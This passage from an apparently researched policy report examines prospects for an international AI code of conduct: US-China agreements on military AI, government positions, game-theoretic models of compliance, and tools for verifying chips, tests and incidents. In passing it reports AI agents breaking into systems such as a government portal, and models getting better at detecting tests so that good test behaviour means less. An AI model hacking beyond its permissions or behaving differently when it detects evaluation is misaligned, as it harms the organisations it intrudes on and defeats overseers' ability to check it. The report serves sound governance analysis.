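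Sanctions and export controls are another grievance. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and blamed "unilateral coercive measures" for widening the gap (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Iran is hardly typical, because it is under heavy sanctions and at odds with the United States. But India is a US partner, and Clubic reports that its prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared Macron's worry about a sudden cut-off.

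China's president, Xi Jinping, has promised these countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, cooperation centres with the African Union and other regional groups, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. Chinese developers also give away capable open-weight models. These accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than American models, according to a study that Clubic cites. China would resist a code that made open release very difficult, because it gains influence from these models, and so would governments whose companies and universities use them.

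Developing countries do not act as a bloc. Kenya and South Africa backed the Call for Control, Brazil helped found WAICO, and India joined the American partnership on supply chains. Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and also supports the Hiroshima process.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China reached a narrow agreement before Trump returned to office. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a position China had never stated before (KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024)).

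Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed at the earlier meetings to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 26 September the two countries announced a dialogue on AI. They also agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, but had not settled the details by the Shenzhen meeting (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

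If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. Washington could use such a channel to explain quickly what had happened, provided the company had told the US government. The channel would therefore work much better if developers in both countries had to report serious incidents promptly.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave two different accounts of what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed about military AI at the Shenzhen talks on 19 November. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent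 says*). Using a drone that picks its own target in a small clash would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one.

China's account was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The military agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

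The accounts are compatible because keeping humans in charge of military decisions is one way to keep AI under human control. But without a shared text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement. Neither account mentions any duty for AI developers, such as testing models before release.

The rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that competition would not affect the military agreement. The two governments seem able to discuss specific accidents and weapons while competing over almost everything else.

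### Which disagreements could a code bridge?

The table simplifies the positions. Views within each government vary, and developing countries differ a good deal among themselves.

| Government | Who should write the rules? | Should they be binding? | What worries it most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Itself, with chosen partners | Not internationally | Hacking, weapons, losing its lead to China |
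| China | The UN, with WAICO in support | At home; abroad, by consensus | Loss of control, misuse, foreign export controls |
| European Union | A wide group, using a text close to EU law | Yes | Large-scale harm, dependence on foreign technology |
| Japan | The G7 and the countries that support the Hiroshima process | Each country should choose | Cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Many developing countries | The UN | Views differ | Exclusion from decisions and computing power |

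The disagreement over whether rules should be binding looks the easiest to resolve. A code could set a result that developers must achieve and let each government decide how to make sure they do. For example, it could say that a developer's AI agents must not enter other organisations' systems without permission, and that if they do, the developer must warn the victim and the victim's government within three days.

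Governments could adopt a shared code of conduct without accepting one another's laws or regulators. The EU could enforce the code through the AI Office. Japan could issue guidance and ask its AI safety institute to help companies follow it. China could order its developers to comply. The United States could rely on the White House Accord and add a deadline for warnings. Six companies have already promised under the accord that their models will not hack in unintended ways.

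The result has to be specific, though. The Hiroshima code already lets states choose their methods, but it rarely specifies a result that anyone can check.

Rules that specify results rather than methods also work badly for rare disasters. A biological attack would reveal too late that a developer had not been careful enough, so a code has to call for some precautions in advance, such as testing by people independent of the company. This revives part of the dispute over methods, because governments may not trust the same testers. European officials might not accept an auditor chosen by an American company, and European and American officials might both doubt that a Chinese state laboratory was independent. This distrust would remain even if every government agreed on the code's wording.

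Governments could reduce some of their disagreement over risks by limiting a code to a short list of them. The US and Chinese governments both worry about hacking of infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and AI agents that get out of control. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, and other companies then reported similar incidents. Because "control" has different meanings, a code could instead set a concrete requirement, for example that a developer can shut down any model it is running and has shown that the shutdown works.

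An international code would probably have to leave out other risks. The Hiroshima code lists threats to democratic values, but the Chinese government is unlikely to accept what the G7 meant by that term. Military uses need separate talks, because a code for commercial developers would not bind armed forces. The EU would lose little by leaving these subjects out, since its own laws would still apply in Europe.

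Governments disagree about which forum should adopt the rules, and better wording cannot settle that. They could avoid this dispute by adopting the same short text in several forums, with the United States endorsing it alongside its partners and China endorsing it at the UN. Many countries, including Indonesia, already take part in rival groups. But someone would have to write the first draft, and Washington and Beijing would each be suspicious of a draft from the other.

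A code for developers also cannot give Barbados more computing power or lift American controls on chips. Developing countries may still make access to computing power a condition of their support. Richer governments would then need to offer something alongside the code, such as money for the regional pools or free use of a testing laboratory. The chip controls are harder to trade away because American officials see them as protection against China. Xi considers them an abuse of national security, so each new round of controls will make it harder for the two governments to agree on anything else.

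## Could states check that others keep a code?

States could already check parts of a code by reading safety frameworks, testing models, counting chips and visiting data centres. It is much harder to tell what a large group of chips is doing, which states would need to know to check a limit on training. How good the checks need to be depends on what a state could gain by breaking a code it agrees with.

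### A code that both states want and both break

Suppose two states agree that their developers will hold back any model that fails a safety test. Each state can keep the code or secretly let its developers break it. The table gives the value of each outcome to both states, with the first state's figure first.

| | Second state keeps | Second state breaks |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
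| First state breaks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states would rather both keep the code (3 each) than both break it (1 each). But if the second state keeps the code, the first gets 4 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. If the second state breaks the code, the first gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. The first state therefore does better by breaking the code whatever the second does. The second state faces the same choice, so both break the code and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

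Checks help only if a penalty follows. Let p be the chance that a breach is detected and F the penalty, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A state that breaks the code while the other keeps it now expects 4 − pF. Keeping the code is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4 − pF, or pF ≥ 1.

If the chance of detection is 80%, a penalty of 1.25 is enough. If it is 25%, the penalty must be at least 4, which is everything the lone breaker gets. With no penalty, even perfect detection makes no difference.

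The penalty could be that the other state stops keeping the code too. If a breach ends cooperation for one later round, the breaching state's payoff in that round drops from 3 to 1. The penalty F is then 2, and a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. This threat is weak if the state that broke the code gains a lasting lead, because it may no longer need the other state's cooperation.

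### When the problem is trust

Now reduce the lone breaker's payoff from 4 to 2 and leave the other numbers unchanged. A state that is sure the other will keep the code gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it, so it has no reason to cheat. But it still gets 0 if it keeps the code alone. Let q be the probability that the other state keeps the code:

- Keeping the code is worth 3q on average.
- Breaking it is worth 2q + 1(1 − q), or q + 1.

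Keeping the code is at least as good as breaking it when 3q ≥ q + 1, or q ≥ 1/2. A state that thinks the other is less than 50% likely to keep the code will break it, even though it would prefer that both kept it.

Here the code can survive without penalties, and checks help mainly by letting each state show that it is complying. False alarms are especially harmful, since a mistaken accusation could push q below one half and end a code that both states were keeping. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates verification methods on false alarms, effectiveness, confidentiality, security, cost and setup time.

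### Which example is closer to the facts?

It probably depends on what the code requires. Skipping a month of safety tests gains a developer about a month, which is small compared with usual estimates of the American lead over China. The main problem with a code on testing may therefore be trust. A limit on training is closer to the first example, because a state that ignores it can keep adding to its advantage.

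In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause.

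ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is less pessimistic. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American models, and argues that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American developers so closely. One way they follow them is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American developers' computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

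If that is right, China would gain less from breaking the code alone than Amodei fears. But the evidence on distillation is thin, and the estimate covers only one side. Because China is behind, it could lose a great deal by keeping a limit that the United States ignored. The two governments might therefore stand to gain or lose different amounts under the same code.

Suspicion could also make a code fail, even if neither the United States nor China would gain by cheating. Qian found that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down could not say how big it had to be, and argues that anxiety about China matters more than the measured gap. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

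Both governments would also see much less reason to break a limit alone if they came to believe that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger the country that built it. Scher and colleagues hold that belief, but they judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### What states could check now

| What to check | How | Ready now? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
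| Safety frameworks | Read them and compare versions | Yes | Whether the company follows them |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests by AI safety institutes | Partly | Models the developer does not hand over |
| Incidents | Compare developers' reports with victims' records | Partly | Incidents that nobody notices |
| Training compute | Company records, chip locations, power use, network traffic | Records yes; most remote tools are still experimental | Gains from better algorithms |
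| Data centres | Visits by inspectors | Yes, with the host's consent | Secret sites, and activity between visits |

#### Safety frameworks and incident reports

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that government bodies can check. Foreign officials can also read the frameworks that developers publish under the law, and doing so is the easiest check available to another state.

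However, a document is weak evidence of conduct. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin.

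The newsletter also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the claim more believable. Domestic law can support an international code in the same way. A foreign government has more reason to believe a report if lying in it is an offence and it trusts the other country's courts.

Incident reports are easier to cross-check than frameworks, because victims keep their own records. If a developer reports no incidents but hospitals abroad have logs of its agents breaking in, the hospitals' governments will know that something is wrong. How quickly developers disclose incidents also matters. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel wants California to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days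 to 48 hours.

The panel also suggested that state officials, rather than AI companies, could assign auditors. An employee of the evaluator METR had told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. A foreign government would have even more reason to doubt an auditor chosen by the developer.

#### Tests by the network of AI safety institutes

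States cannot tell from documents what a model can do, so they also need tests. If two institutes test the same model in different ways and get different results, they may not know whether the difference comes from the model or the method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is trying to reduce this problem.

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). They met in San Diego in December 2025, dropped "AI Safety" from the network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). They also began to identify where they agreed on automated evaluation, in which software runs and scores the tests. Their July 2026 guide to it, NAAIMES's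 *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to set an evaluation's aims and choose suitable tests.

Governments need a shared method before they can accept one another's results. But the network cannot make a developer hand over a model, and China is not a member. China may also doubt the network's neutrality. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

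Tests have technical limits as well. A developer could submit a safer version of a model than the one it uses internally. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

#### Chips and data centres

If a company trains a model but keeps it internal, inspectors have no product to test and would have to look at the hardware to detect the training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" because inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and storage sites without any new technology. But visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

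Nuclear inspectors can distinguish weapons-grade uranium from ordinary reactor fuel because the two are physically different, but the same AI chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Counting chips is therefore not enough. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise argues that more access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet.

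Researchers are working on tools that would need less access:

- **Location.** A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive. Video inspection of data centres is better established, but setting it up is fairly invasive.
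- **Electric current.** Training and serving a model may draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where training was hidden inside work declared as serving. This is a long way from monitoring a data centre with thousands of chips.
- **Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The method avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust, but the record is only raw evidence, and inspectors would still have to establish what the chips had been doing.

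Several imperfect checks can work well together. If three independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In the first example, this would reduce the necessary penalty from about 3.3 to 1.5. But the checks have to be independent. Video inspection, current sensors and traffic records would all miss a secret data centre, so states would also need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find undeclared sites.

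### Why training compute is a weak trigger

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 start at 10^25 and 10^26 training operations, respectively. Such thresholds are attractive because developers can calculate the number in advance and frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips. But the number of operations is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A code that required outside testing only above 10^26 operations would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

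Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said recent progress owed more to better algorithms than to more computing power (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He added that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Anthropic said most of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, but a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that its largest models may have used more.

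Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and soon after would need fewer than 10^25, the threshold Anthropic has recommended since June 2026.

Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. A 90-day training run would then need roughly:

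- 32,000 chips for 10^26 operations;
- 3,200 chips for 10^25;
- 320 chips for 10^24.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But the agreement would stop most frontier development and restrict research on algorithms, so it is far more demanding than any code that governments have discussed.

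Lower thresholds affect more developers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could raise costs for smaller companies and favour richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Using compute only as a first filter could limit the cost. A developer above a low threshold would run a short set of standard tests, and would face heavier duties only if its model did well on dangerous tasks.

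OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the index (137 against 149). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

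Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the company. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the total computing power a company spends on improving its models. That would stop a developer from dividing its work into many small runs. But an inspector would have to know the purpose of each computation, not just its size. In general, the better a measure tracks danger, the more access to the company it needs and the harder it is for outsiders to check.

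### Open-weight models and states outside the code

A code binds only its members, and capable models spread quickly beyond them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

The gap varies with the test. It was six to seven months for hacking ability in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the public scores probably make open models look closer than they are.

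Suppose the members of a code hold back a model that can break into hospital networks, and six months later a developer in a non-member state releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Anyone can then download it, so the code has delayed public access to that ability by only six months. The delay is still valuable if hospitals use the time to repair their software.

The gap could also grow if members slow down. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, if American developers kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. The delay would matter less if Chinese developers could steal the models or discover the same methods themselves.

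Open weights do have one advantage for verification, since an AI safety institute can download the model and test it as often as it likes without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, for example, could rank Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking without having an agreement with Z.ai. But these tests come after release, when it is too late to keep the model private.

Which states stay out matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-China agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, compared with about six months for a pause by the United States alone. Members could offer other states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or limit those states' supply of chips. But export controls do little to restrict access to a model already on the internet.

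### Would inspection give away secrets?

A developer's most valuable secrets include its model weights and training methods. An inspector from a rival state could pass these on to competitors, or learn how to attack the data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information. The state that is ahead has the most to lose, which gives the United States in particular a reason to refuse inspections.

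The objection applies even when the inspectors come from a friendly organisation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR deep access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. It seems very unlikely to show the same evidence to Chinese officials.

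One reply is that a trusted evaluator can examine secrets without revealing them. METR, for example, could still publish its main conclusions about risk, describe what Anthropic had removed, and disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the employee-like access the company has promised would extend this approach to evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. This works between states only if both trust the evaluators, and few organisations are likely to satisfy both Washington and Beijing. A joint team might, but it would bring back the risk of leaks.

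Inspections can also be designed to reveal fewer secrets. For nuclear warheads, researchers have studied devices that compare a weapon with a reference and show only whether the two match. Inspectors could similarly gather evidence about a data centre from chip locations, electric current and external network traffic, without getting the model weights. These tools would need thorough testing, because detailed measurements might reveal more than their designers intended.

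Companies may also overestimate what some secrets are worth. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's training figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but said the subject was too important to keep quiet about. Developers already send the EU's AI Office unredacted safety frameworks, although giving documents to a regulator in an allied country is much less risky than letting in a rival country's inspectors.

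The objection therefore applies strongly to inspections that would expose source code or training methods, but only weakly to incident reports and chip counts. A code of conduct on testing and reporting could avoid most of the risk, but a limit on training could not, because states would need to know what the chips were being used for, and the tools that might show this without exposing secrets are still mostly experimental.
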